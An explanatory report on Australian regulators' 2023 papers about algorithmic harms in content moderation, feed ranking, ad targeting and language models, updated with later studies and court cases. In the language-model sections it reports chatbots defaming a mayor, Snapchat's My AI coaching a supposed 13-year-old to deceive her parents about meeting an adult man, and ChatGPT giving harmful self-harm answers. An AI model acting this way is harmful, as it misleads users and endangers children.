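# The Digital Platform Regulators Forum's 2023 working papers on algorithms and their harms

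## What are the two papers, and which algorithms do they examine?

The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) is a group of four Australian regulators that share information and coordinate their work on digital platforms such as social media services, search engines and online marketplaces. The forum published two working papers on 23 November 2023, the day it launched its website. The first, *Literature summary*, is dated June 2023 and surveys research on the harms of algorithms that platforms use to moderate content, recommend content and target advertising. The second, dated 25 October 2023, covers only large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs.

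According to the joint press release (OAIC, 2023), the regulators wrote the first paper to build a common understanding of the algorithms that matter to their work, and the second to give an overview of LLMs and their effect on each regulator's role. The first paper lists regulatory initiatives from around the world without evaluating them. The second proposes no changes to the law, though the forum attached a separate submission to government. Between the papers' drafting and publication, the US president signed an executive order on AI, and Australia, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI.

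### The four regulators and their forum

Each member is responsible for a different body of law. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the rules on competition, consumer protection, fair trading and product safety. It also runs long market inquiries, including one into digital platform services that began in February 2020. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) regulates media and communications, and since 2020 it has overseen a voluntary industry code on misinformation. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Privacy Act. The Act's 13 principles govern how personal information is handled from collection to destruction, so they apply whenever an organisation they cover uses this information to train, test or run an algorithm.

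The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), the online safety regulator, investigates complaints about illegal content, intimate images shared without consent, cyberbullying of children and serious abuse of adults. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, it can also require services to report on their safety practices, and it uses that power to ask about their moderation and recommendation algorithms. Of the four regulators, eSafety came closest in 2023 to seeing directly into the systems that the first paper describes.

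The regulators set up DP-REG in March 2022 because a single platform's activities can fall under several of their responsibilities. A social media feed relies on personal information, which is the OAIC's concern. The same feed can carry misinformation (ACMA), show a child harmful material (eSafety) and promote the platform's own products ahead of a rival's (ACCC). The four regulators use the forum to share information about such overlaps. It makes no decisions and gives its members no new powers.

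The four agency heads made algorithms a priority at a meeting on 28 June 2022. The communique, OAIC's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum names algorithms, digital transparency and increased collaboration* (2022), lists what they meant to examine: recommendations and profiling, moderation, the promotion of disinformation, harmful content, and the ranking and display of products. Nearly every item falls to more than one regulator, which explains much of the choice, although the communique gives little explicit argument for it. The heads also made transparency a priority for the same year, reasoning that platforms hold far more power and information than their users do.

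### How the regulators made the first paper

In the communique, DP-REG promised research, engagement with industry, meetings with experts and workshops. The paper that followed a year later is based on desk research, for which staff read material their agencies had readily available. DP-REG doesn't give search terms or rules for choosing studies, and the endnotes mix peer-reviewed articles with newspaper stories, think-tank reports and the regulators' own earlier statements. This is a reasonable way for four agencies to reach a shared understanding, but a weak way to establish how common or severe a harm is. The regulators do not claim to have covered every impact or every relevant source.

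Despite its broad title, the paper covers only services that consumers use and leaves out systems that serve businesses, such as those that recommend job applicants to recruiters. The regulators also left out algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software keeps sellers' prices high with or without an agreement between the sellers, because they wanted to focus on the types of algorithm most relevant to all four members. Most of the studies come from the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe, and the regulators found little research on how the same harms affect Australians.

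The paper classifies each harm by the kind of system involved (moderation, recommendation or advertising), by whom it affects (individuals, society or both), and by theme (fairness, trust or safety). For instance, biased results count as a fairness problem, misinformation as a trust problem, and exposure to harmful content as a safety problem. The regulators note that the themes overlap and that some harms could fit under several.

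These themes suit some members better than others. Safety is eSafety's field, and the trust column covers much of what concerns ACMA, namely misinformation, news and polarisation. Competition and privacy, the main concerns of the ACCC and the OAIC, have no theme of their own. An endnote places competition under fairness, where its only entry in the summary table is "threats to competition", listed only for recommender systems. Privacy is spread across the themes, with the incentive to collect more data under fairness and people's loss of control over their information under all three. In the second paper the regulators dropped this scheme and gave competition and privacy a section each, which is better for anyone trying to work out which law applies.

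Britain's equivalent body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), covered similar ground a year earlier in *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022). That paper has six areas of focus, including healthy competition, and a separate section on benefits. It draws on comments from academics, companies and consumer groups. It also discusses collusion, citing two poster sellers on Amazon who used repricing software to carry out an illegal agreement not to undercut each other.

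### Content moderation

Algorithmic moderation finds content that may break a platform's rules and then does something about it. There are two main ways of finding it.

Matching can find only material that someone has already identified and added to a database. The software reduces an image or video to a short digital signature, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known material, such as child sexual abuse images. If the hashes match, the platform can block the upload at once. DP-REG considers the risk nil or negligible when the database comes from an expert organisation, and cites a reported error rate of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, a widely used matching tool.

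Platforms need predictive models to assess new material. People label a large set of posts as acceptable or not, and a model learns the patterns that separate the two groups. It then estimates the probability that a new post breaks the rules, and the platform chooses how high that probability must be before it acts. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful posts but also more innocent ones, so some error is unavoidable.

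Besides removing a post, a platform can suspend the account, leave the post out of recommendations, or quietly show it to fewer people (shadowbanning). It can also combine software with human judgment. In 2019, Facebook's software picked out sensational health claims by looking for typical phrases, and moderators or fact checkers then decided whether to push those posts down the feed.

### Recommendation

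A recommender system ranks content for each user by predicting how that user will respond. It uses data on what the person has done on the platform, what their contacts have done, and often what the person does elsewhere online. Some systems find items similar to those the person chose before, others recommend what people with similar tastes liked, and many combine the two methods. The system then scores the candidates, shows the highest scorers, and records what the person does next for use in later predictions.

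The platform decides what counts as a good score. It may want clicks now, longer use over months, a more varied feed, or some mixture. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a system predicts how likely a particular reader is to click on each post, how likely to share it, and how likely to stay for a long read. It multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on a click is 1 and on a share 5. The last two columns give the total when the weight on a long read is 1 and when it is 5.

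| Invented post | Click | Share | Long read | Score, long read weighted 1 | Score, long read weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shocking headline | 30% | 4% | 3% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| B: careful explainer | 15% | 2% | 12% | 0.37 | 0.85 |

Post A comes first with the lower weight and post B with the higher one, and the order flips once the weight passes about 2.8. The order changes only because the platform's priorities have changed, since the posts and the reader are the same.

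Real systems work on the same principle with many more terms. X, formerly Twitter, is unusual among large platforms in publishing its ranking code. Twitter had released an earlier version of its formula, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned then that platforms change their weights often. X published a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

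The newest release dates from after 24 November 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick, who read the code with the help of an AI model, lists weights of 0.708 for a like, 0.274 for a click, 20 for copying a post's link and none for a bookmark. Negative responses lower the score, with weights of −55.72 for "not interested" and −234 for a report.

The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will like or report a post, not a count of likes or reports, so one report doesn't wipe out hundreds of likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the walk-through of the August code, explains this. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance of one is tiny and needs a large weight to have any effect. Using invented chances again, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report would lower a post's score by about 0.023 points, while a 5% chance of a like would raise it by about 0.035.

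A single weight also means little without the others. X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and the newest release, from −43.2 to −55.72. But it also raised the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to about 79.

The sum does not settle the final order either. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, while posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of theirs. The newest release includes a rule that would remove the reply points from posts that solicit replies, but Mick could not confirm that it is live because the last switch is missing from the public files.

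DP-REG, the Australian regulators' forum, separates recommendation, which is personal to each user, from softer kinds of moderation, which treat a post the same way for every viewer. X's code also blurs that distinction, because following an author turns off 26 of the visibility checks, so the system can hide a post from strangers and still show it to followers. X made some of this easier to see in August with an update that, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, lets users check their own content for restrictions.

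The first paper attributes about 80% of Netflix viewing hours, 70% of YouTube video views and 35% of Amazon purchases to recommender systems, to show how much people's online activity depends on them. The regulators did not produce these figures or get them directly from the companies. The Netflix and YouTube figures come from a 2019 article by the researchers J. Cobbe and J. Singh, *Regulating Recommending*. The Amazon figure comes from a February 2020 report on online targeting by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British advisory body. The figures were therefore at least three years old when DP-REG published them, and it doesn't say when the underlying measurements were made. Hours, views and purchases are also different measures, and viewers might have found some recommended films anyway. The figures support little more than the claim that recommendation is a main route to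 content.

### Targeted advertising

In targeted advertising, the platform also predicts how people will respond, but advertisers pay for the result. Advertisements reach particular people because of what someone has inferred about them, so two readers of the same page can see different ones.

1. **Audience.** The advertiser chooses the traits of the people it wants, or supplies a list of existing customers and has the platform find others who resemble them (a "lookalike" audience).
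2. **Bid.** When someone in that audience opens a page or an app, a space for an advertisement becomes available. Software decides on each advertiser's behalf whether to bid and how much. In real-time bidding, the request for bids can itself pass on personal information about the user.
3. **Auction.** Another algorithm picks the winning bid.
4. **Delivery.** The advertisement appears, sometimes in a design that an algorithm has also helped to choose. Platforms favour people whom they predict will find it relevant, which can skew who sees it even when the advertiser asked for a neutral audience.
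5. **Measurement.** The system records how people respond and reports back to the advertiser. Advertisers can run two versions side by side to see which works better, and the results shape the next round of targeting.

Detailed profiles improve almost every step, which gives platforms a standing reason to collect more data.

### Large language models

An LLM produces text instead of ranking or filtering what others have made. In the second paper, DP-REG describes how a chatbot responds to a prompt. The model first turns the prompt into a series of numbers, giving similar queries similar values. Some models also include the earlier conversation. The numbers then pass through a neural network, made up of layers of small units called nodes. Each node applies its weights to the numbers it receives and passes on the result. The system converts the last layer's numbers back into text, which some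 chatbots check for offensive or prohibited content before the user sees it.

This is a fair outline for a lay reader, but it omits an important step. An LLM builds its answer by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text and adding it to what came before. The regulators' comparison with a phone's autocomplete is therefore more accurate than their list of steps. They also illustrate the need for vast training data with a reported figure of 1 trillion parameters for GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time. Parameters are the weights inside the network, so that figure describes the size of the model, not the amount of text it was trained on.

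The word "weights" can mislead because it refers to two different things. The weights in X's ranking formula are a short list of numbers in a settings file that staff can edit one by one. An LLM's weights are produced by training, and there are far too many for anyone to see what each contributes. Outsiders can learn something about a platform's priorities from published ranking weights, but they would learn very little from an LLM's weights without much more research.

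In 2023 it made sense to cover recommender systems and LLMs in separate papers, but the two now overlap on X. PPC Land reported that the ranking model X released in January 2026 uses a transformer, the network design behind LLMs, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. According to Mick, Grok also runs the spam check that labels posts as fishing for replies, so a language model now helps moderate the same feed.

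## What harms to safety and public debate do the papers describe, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of the harms the first paper lists under safety and trust fall within the remits of eSafety and ACMA. They range from abuse that moderation misses to feeds that steer children towards dangerous material. The regulators' evidence is very uneven, with some claims resting on large studies and others on a single newspaper article or blog post. Experiments published since the paper was written have made parts of its discussion of polarisation out of date.

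### Errors in moderation

Moderation systems produce false positives when they treat harmless posts as harmful, and false negatives when they let harmful posts through. DP-REG's examples are educational material on breastfeeding that software labels as pornography, and disinformation that passes for credible news. Either error can harm people. Abuse that stays up can drive its targets offline, and one user was banned after trying to warn Twitter about a pro-Kremlin campaign.

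A slur in a threat and the same slur in the victim's description of that threat may get similar scores, so changing the threshold for removal either leaves more threats up or removes more victims' posts.

Rarity makes this worse. In the invented example below, a platform carries 1 billion posts, of which 0.1%, or 1 million, break its rules.

| Invented classifier | Bad posts removed | Bad posts missed | Harmless posts removed |
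|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time on both kinds of post | 990,000 | 10,000 | 9.99 million |
| Higher threshold: catches 80% of bad posts, spares 99.9% of harmless ones | 800,000 | 200,000 | 999,000 |

With the 99% classifier, ten of every eleven posts the platform removes are harmless, because harmless posts outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. The higher threshold cuts wrongful removals by 90% but lets through 20 times as many bad posts.

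Hash matching avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't have to judge new images. DP-REG's figure for PhotoDNA, one error in 50 billion, comes from Farid, one of the tool's developers. He gave it as the "expected" error rate in written testimony to a US congressional committee, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), and described no test. The number may have begun as a target. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that Microsoft, Farid and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children made it a requirement for such a tool in 2008.

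Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium then ran PhotoDNA on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. At a strict setting, it produced one false match and missed 24.1% of the images that looked the same to a person. At a looser setting, it produced 32 false matches and missed 17.8%. The researchers put the false positive rates at 0.001% and 0.03%, far higher than Farid's figure.

The test compared every photograph with every other, about 20 billion pairs, so one false match is close to Farid's rate per comparison. But a platform compares each upload with a whole database, so the rate per upload is much higher. If the database held a million hashes, one error in 20 billion comparisons would mean a false match for about one upload in 20,000. The researchers' rates may not hold for other images, because celebrity portraits probably resemble one another more than ordinary photographs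 do, and the researchers had no access to real abuse material.

Figures from companies are less alarming, but they measure something different, the share of flagged items that turned out to be mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), human reviewers in 2024 could not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that Google's hash matching flagged in the European Union, or 0.54%. Meta's figure was 0.12%, but it includes only decisions the company reversed, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody contested. Yubo, a social app, reported 13% for detecting new abuse material and grooming, which requires prediction.

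Matching therefore remains the much more reliable method. It is also valuable, since Farid credited PhotoDNA with more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports made to the US centre in 2018. But DP-REG went too far in calling the risk of matching "nil or negligible". Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* refers to "non-negligible inaccuracy" and to the need to trust the databases. The software will find every copy of any image in a database, including images that should not be there.

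### Bias against minority speakers

Errors matter more when they repeatedly affect the same people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied several widely used collections of tweets that people had rated for toxicity. Tweets with features of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, tended to get higher toxicity ratings. Models that the researchers trained on those ratings learned the same pattern. They were up to twice as likely to label tweets "offensive" if the tweets were in the dialect or were written by people who identified themselves as African American.

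Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech* quotes a report by the news site Vox that gives the ratios as 1.5 for tweets by African Americans and 2.2 for tweets in the dialect. Sap and colleagues also told human raters a tweet's likely dialect or its author's race before they judged it. Vox reported that this reduced the bias against tweets associated with Black speech by 11%, which suggests that some of the problem starts with raters who misread the dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained models on five sets of Twitter data and found racial bias in all five.

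That is good evidence that biased labels produce biased classifiers. It doesn't measure how many posts any platform wrongly removed, because the researchers tested models they had trained themselves, and a post labelled "offensive" isn't necessarily removed.

DP-REG goes further, calling the marginalising of opposing views and the effect on vulnerable communities the "strongest indication" of harm from algorithmic moderation. It also writes of "strong, quantitative indications" that marginalised groups suffer more, but its sources hardly support the word "quantitative". The regulators rely on one *Washington Post* article about coded language for the examples about LGBTQIA+ creators and women's health. They cite a post on a legal blog for the statement that platforms remove more content from women and people of colour. The finding that a Google tool scored the single word "Arabs" as 63% toxic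 and "I love fuhrer" as 3% comes from a 2017 essay on Medium. It is striking but covers only two phrases. Sap and colleagues' paper is the main quantitative study among these sources. The regulators themselves call for more research to quantify the effects, which reflects the state of the evidence better than their claim of "strong, quantitative indications".

Some of the most serious harm the paper describes here came from people's decisions as well as software. A United Nations mission found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in spreading racial vilification in Myanmar. Facebook also banned an insurgent group that was resisting the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya minority, and a more accurate classifier would have enforced that ban more thoroughly. The company acknowledged that its American teams had lacked local knowledge.

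### How feeds amplify harmful content

A recommender system can promote harmful content without identifying it as harmful. If a teenager lingers on a post about extreme dieting, the system shows more posts like it, and adds more each time the teenager pauses on one. Weak moderation contributes to this because posts that fall just short of breaking the rules can still be recommended. People can also manipulate the system by buying engagement. DP-REG cites researchers who bought more than 3,000 comments, 25,000 likes, 20,000 views and 5,000 followers for €300.

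On eating disorders, DP-REG cites *Designing for Disorder* (2022), by the Australian advocacy group Reset Australia. *Designing for Disorder* reported that Instagram amplified pro-anorexia content to teenagers and to children as young as 10, and that 32% of girls see content promoting, glamorising or normalising extreme weight loss several times a day. DP-REG gives no sample size for that figure and doesn't explain how the group obtained it. The figure also doesn't separate posts that the system recommended from posts by accounts the girls had chosen to follow. It is evidence of a serious problem of exposure, but not of how much of that exposure the ranking caused or how many girls became ill.

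The regulators' other evidence on children has a similar gap. They cite a review linking time on Instagram with self-harm, but teenagers who are already distressed may spend more time there. They also cite eSafety's finding that 71% of children aged 14 to 17 have seen sexual images online, but that figure covers the whole internet, however the images reached them.

A study of adults' political feeds gives better evidence for the mechanism, though not for illness. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed for the same users. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had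 picked.

### Does false news travel faster?

DP-REG describes the same result in two ways. In the first paper, it reports that false stories are 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and that true stories take about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. In the joint submission to government, it wrote that false stories spread "at six times the rate" of factual ones.

The first paper is closer to the original study, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). The study followed about 126,000 cascades, which are chains of retweets that start from a single tweet. The stories had circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and six fact-checking organisations had ruled on them. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a chain ten retweets deep, so no single "rate" describes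 the difference.

In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander reanalysed the data. False stories tended to produce bigger cascades, which naturally differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as depth. When the researchers compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in structure almost disappeared. The simpler finding that people were more likely to pass on false stories still holds.

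Neither result provides much evidence about recommender systems, although the first paper uses the study to show how they promote misinformation. Twitter displayed tweets mainly in chronological order until 2016, so there was little algorithmic ranking for most of the study period. Vosoughi and colleagues also found that bots sped up true and false stories about equally, and attributed the difference in their spread to human choices.

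People who see a false story also don't necessarily act on it. DP-REG is suitably careful on this point, citing Eady and colleagues (2023). *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* linked survey answers from 1,496 Americans to the posts in their feeds during the 2016 election campaign. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Because they didn't control who saw the posts, they can't rule out every effect, but the result is evidence against large ones.

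### Echo chambers and polarisation

An echo chamber is a closed setting where people hear mostly views like their own. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that ranking algorithms create without the user choosing it. The regulators call the research on both "mixed". They rely largely on a 2022 Reuters Institute review, which found that partisan echo chambers in online news were generally small and that polarisation had not followed a uniform trend across countries. In an endnote, they also cite a test of Google News in which people with different politics in different American states received very similar stories about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

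The review separates ideological polarisation (how far people disagree on issues) from affective polarisation (how much they dislike the other side). This distinction helps interpret the experiments published after June 2023, which tested the effect of feeds much more directly.

| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues (2023) | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | Order of time for three months | None detected on either kind of polarisation |
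| Nyhan and colleagues (2023) | 23,377 on Facebook | About a third less content from like-minded sources for three months | None detected on eight measures |
| Piccardi and colleagues (2025) | 1,256 on X | More or fewer hostile partisan posts for ten days | Just over 2 points on a 100-point scale of feeling towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues (2026) | 4,965 on X | Algorithmic feed or order of time for seven weeks | More conservative views on some issues after the algorithm was turned on |

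The two experiments published in 2023 took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, found that people without the usual ranking spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their attitudes barely changed. Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea more directly and also found that attitudes barely changed.

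However, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that Meta had made emergency changes to its standard feed around the election, which cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. Participants who kept that feed may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual.

Piccardi and colleagues ran the experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* without needing a platform's permission. Volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down the feed. People who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder. The shift of 2 points is small for one person, but the researchers compare it to about three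 years of change in the American population. The experiment ran for only ten days, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues) may explain why Meta's experiments found so little. Users switched from a time-ordered feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the time-ordered one had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Meta's participants had used an algorithmic feed for years before the researchers turned it off, so any similar influence could already have taken hold.

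The experiments give more reason to worry about hostile content than about echo chambers. Reducing like-minded content had little effect, while changing the amount of hostile content changed how people felt about their political opponents. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation, so even on X a feed can change opinions without making people dislike each other more. DP-REG's description of the evidence as "mixed" was fair in 2023, but there is now direct evidence that ranking can change political attitudes.

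### Political micro-targeting

Advertisers can also aim different political messages at different people based on their location or opinions. The first paper warns that campaigns can find a group's anxieties, test which message exploits them best, and avoid a backlash because opponents never see the message. It also mentions reports that advertising systems charge less for polarising messages because they attract more engagement. The regulators support these claims mainly with a think-tank report, journalism and a podcast interview. These sources are enough to show what campaigns can do, and the lack of public scrutiny is a problem whether or not the messages work.

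Evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive is weaker. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts ran an experiment with 8,587 people, using GPT-4 to tailor messages to individual participants. Both tailored and untailored messages shifted opinion, by 4.83 and 6.20 percentage points respectively, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

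### What language models add

In the second paper, DP-REG examines systems that produce the harmful material themselves. LLMs can give false answers in an authoritative tone, and a chatbot often gives one answer where a search engine would list several sites, so users lose the usual clues to quality. ChatGPT, for example, falsely said an Australian mayor was guilty in a foreign bribery scandal, when he had been the whistleblower.

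This problem persisted after 2023. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy errors in 20%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures don't measure the error rates of assistants in late 2026.

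The same fluency makes deliberate falsehoods cheap to produce. By May 2023 the monitoring company NewsGuard had found 49 sites in seven languages that relied mostly or entirely on LLMs for their articles, some of which promoted vaccine conspiracy theories. The regulators feared that abusers would also use LLMs to flood platforms with hate speech, wording each message differently. That variety would make hash matching less effective, so platforms would again have to rely more on prediction, which makes errors. The second paper establishes that people can do these things at low cost, but offers little evidence of how many readers such material reaches or persuades.

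Its most concrete warning concerns children. Snapchat's My AI, which had gained 150 million users in under two months, gave teenagers advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. It also told a user posing as a 13-year-old how to lie to her parents about meeting a 31-year-old man. Both examples come from one *Washington Post* test.

A larger test two years later found similar failures in ChatGPT. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, wrote prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. It chose the prompts to look for failures, so harmful responses are presumably much less common in ordinary conversations. But the prompts are a more relevant test for a child who is already asking about self-harm than an average across all conversations.

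## What harms to consumers, privacy and competition do the papers describe?

The ACCC and the OAIC deal with algorithms that cause people to lose money, privacy or choice. Some of the evidence is unusually good because courts have examined a few of these cases closely, with access to a company's code and accounts. The most detailed example is the hotel comparison site Trivago, which DP-REG covers in only two sentences of the first paper.

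### Trivago's hotel rankings

Trivago told Australian television viewers that it made it easy to find "the ideal hotel for the best price". Its website gathered offers for each hotel from different booking sites and showed one in large green type. The others appeared in smaller type or behind a "More Deals" button. Of about 111 million clicks between December 2016 and September 2019, 93% went to the green offer.

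Booking sites paid Trivago a fee for each click, and Trivago hid any offer whose fee fell below its minimum. An algorithm scored the remaining offers on price, fee and several other factors, and the highest-scoring offer got the green spot.

The two sides' experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020). The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, built a model to predict which offer would win. In that model, the fee had a relative importance of 53% to 59%, and the price no more than 1%. Trivago's expert, Parkes, tested what happened when the inputs changed and found that price mattered most (46% to 60%), followed by the fee (34% to 45%).

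Parkes explained the gap by describing a neighbourhood where all the apartments cost about the same. Renters there seem to choose based on natural light, but only because nobody visits an apartment that costs much more than the others. The judge did not choose between the two methods, since they answered different questions and the fee was very significant under either method.

DP-REG slightly oversimplifies when it writes that the algorithm was designed to favour the sites that paid the highest fees. The green offer carried the highest fee in 56% of listings. It was more expensive than the cheapest offer in 66.8% of listings, but by 1% or less in almost half of those. In about 11% of all listings, it cost over 10% more than the cheapest offer.

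According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), people clicked about 57 million times on offers shown in green that were not the cheapest. The parties estimated that people who then booked overpaid by about A$37 million, or A$30 million after refunds for cancelled bookings. If about 3% of the clicks led to a booking, as the available data suggest, the average overpayment was a little over A$20.

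Trivago proposed a penalty of up to A$15 million and the ACCC wanted at least A$90 million, but the judge set it at A$44.7 million. That is less than the A$53 million to A$58 million in extra fees that Trivago earned because people did not click on the cheapest offer. But Trivago spent about three-quarters of its Australian revenue on advertising and calculated its Australian profit for 2017 to 2019 at A$6.7 million, so the penalty was more than six times that profit. The ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* gives A$58 million as Trivago's total revenue from the more expensive offers, but the court put it at A$92 million.

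Trivago broke the consumer law by leading people to believe that the green offer was the cheapest or otherwise the best. The ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads* explains that the site also showed red struck-through prices that suggested a saving, when it was often comparing a standard room with a luxury one. The court did not hold that ranking by payment is unlawful, and a site that ranked the same way and said so clearly would have been much harder to prosecute.

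### Scam advertisements

Trivago was responsible for its own claims. It is less clear when a platform is responsible for an advertiser's.

In March 2022 the ACCC sued Meta, which owns Facebook, over advertisements that used prominent Australians' faces to promote cryptocurrency and other money-making schemes. One victim lost more than A$650,000, according to Fortune's *Australian consumer watchdog sues Meta for scam crypto ads* (2022). The ACCC alleged that Meta itself misled people by publishing the advertisements, and that it aided the advertisers or was knowingly concerned in their conduct.

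The High Court made the first route harder in *Google Inc v ACCC* (2013) by holding that Google had not itself made the misleading claims in advertisers' sponsored links. According to the law firm Maddocks, Meta argues that it cannot be responsible for content unless it actually knows the content is false.

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms, Inc. (No 4)* (2025), a Federal Court of Australia judge refused to strike out the claim. Country News' *No end in sight for celeb bait Facebook ad battle* reported that, by a hearing in 2026, the case covered 245 advertisements and alleged losses of at least A$100 million. It still had no trial date, and Meta intended to ask for 12 months to produce documents, which made a trial before 2027 unlikely. In a separate American suit over fake advertisements, brought by the mining magnate Andrew Forrest, a federal judge in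 California ruled against Meta in August 2026 over the destruction of evidence, according to 15min's *JAV teisėjas*.

DP-REG warns that targeting can steer scams towards the people most likely to fall for them. Reuters found evidence of this in Meta's internal documents (*Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, 2025). People who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more of them, because the system treated a click as a sign of interest. Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to advertisers it suspected with less certainty. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It called that estimate rough and overly inclusive.

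### Advertisements that miss some groups

An employer can discriminate on purpose by excluding women from the audience for a job advertisement. It can also discriminate by accident if it asks a platform to find people who resemble its staff and most of the staff are men, because the lookalike audience will probably be mostly men too. Removing sex from the data may not prevent this, because hobbies and shopping habits can act as proxies for sex, as a postcode can for race.

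The ad auction can skew the audience even when the targeting is neutral. DP-REG notes that advertisements tend to cost more to show to women than to men. In an invented example, an employer has A$100 to advertise a job to both sexes. Shops compete harder for women's attention, so the highest rival bid is 5 cents to reach a woman and 4 cents to reach a man. The employer must pay about that much to win each view, so each dollar reaches fewer women than men.

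| How the platform spends A$100 | Men reached | Women reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many views as possible | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Half the money on each sex | 1,250 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| Equal numbers of each sex | 1,111 | 1,111 | 2,222 |

In the example, software that buys the cheapest views excludes women even though nobody wants to exclude them. Reaching men and women equally would shrink the employer's audience by 11%. A real auction would rarely give such an extreme result, because the supply of cheap views runs out.

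Lambrecht and Tucker observed this effect in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019). They ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries without targeting either sex. It reached over 20% more men than women, even though women who saw it were more likely to click. A lack of interest among women is therefore a poor explanation, and the researchers attributed the gap to the higher price of advertising to women.

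Platforms' predictions about who will respond can have a larger effect on who sees an advertisement. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues placed job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting, so the advertiser's choice of audience couldn't explain any difference in who saw them. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female.

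A more recent audit suggests the problem persisted. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann compared how Meta delivered advertisements for public universities and for-profit colleges in the United States. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' advertisements to a relatively larger share of Black users, which matters because some of these colleges have a record of aggressive recruitment and poor results for students. None of these studies measured how many people missed a job or chose a worse college as a result, and none focused on Australia.

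### Why outsiders struggle to check

Because platforms show people different advertisements, a woman who isn't shown a job advertisement has no way of knowing that her male colleague was. Platforms offer public advertising libraries and dashboards, but according to DP-REG these often combine figures, drop older data and omit the detail that would reveal discrimination. Nobody independent verifies them. In the Meta case, the ACCC's barrister referred to a Reuters report that the company had cleaned up its library to stall regulators.

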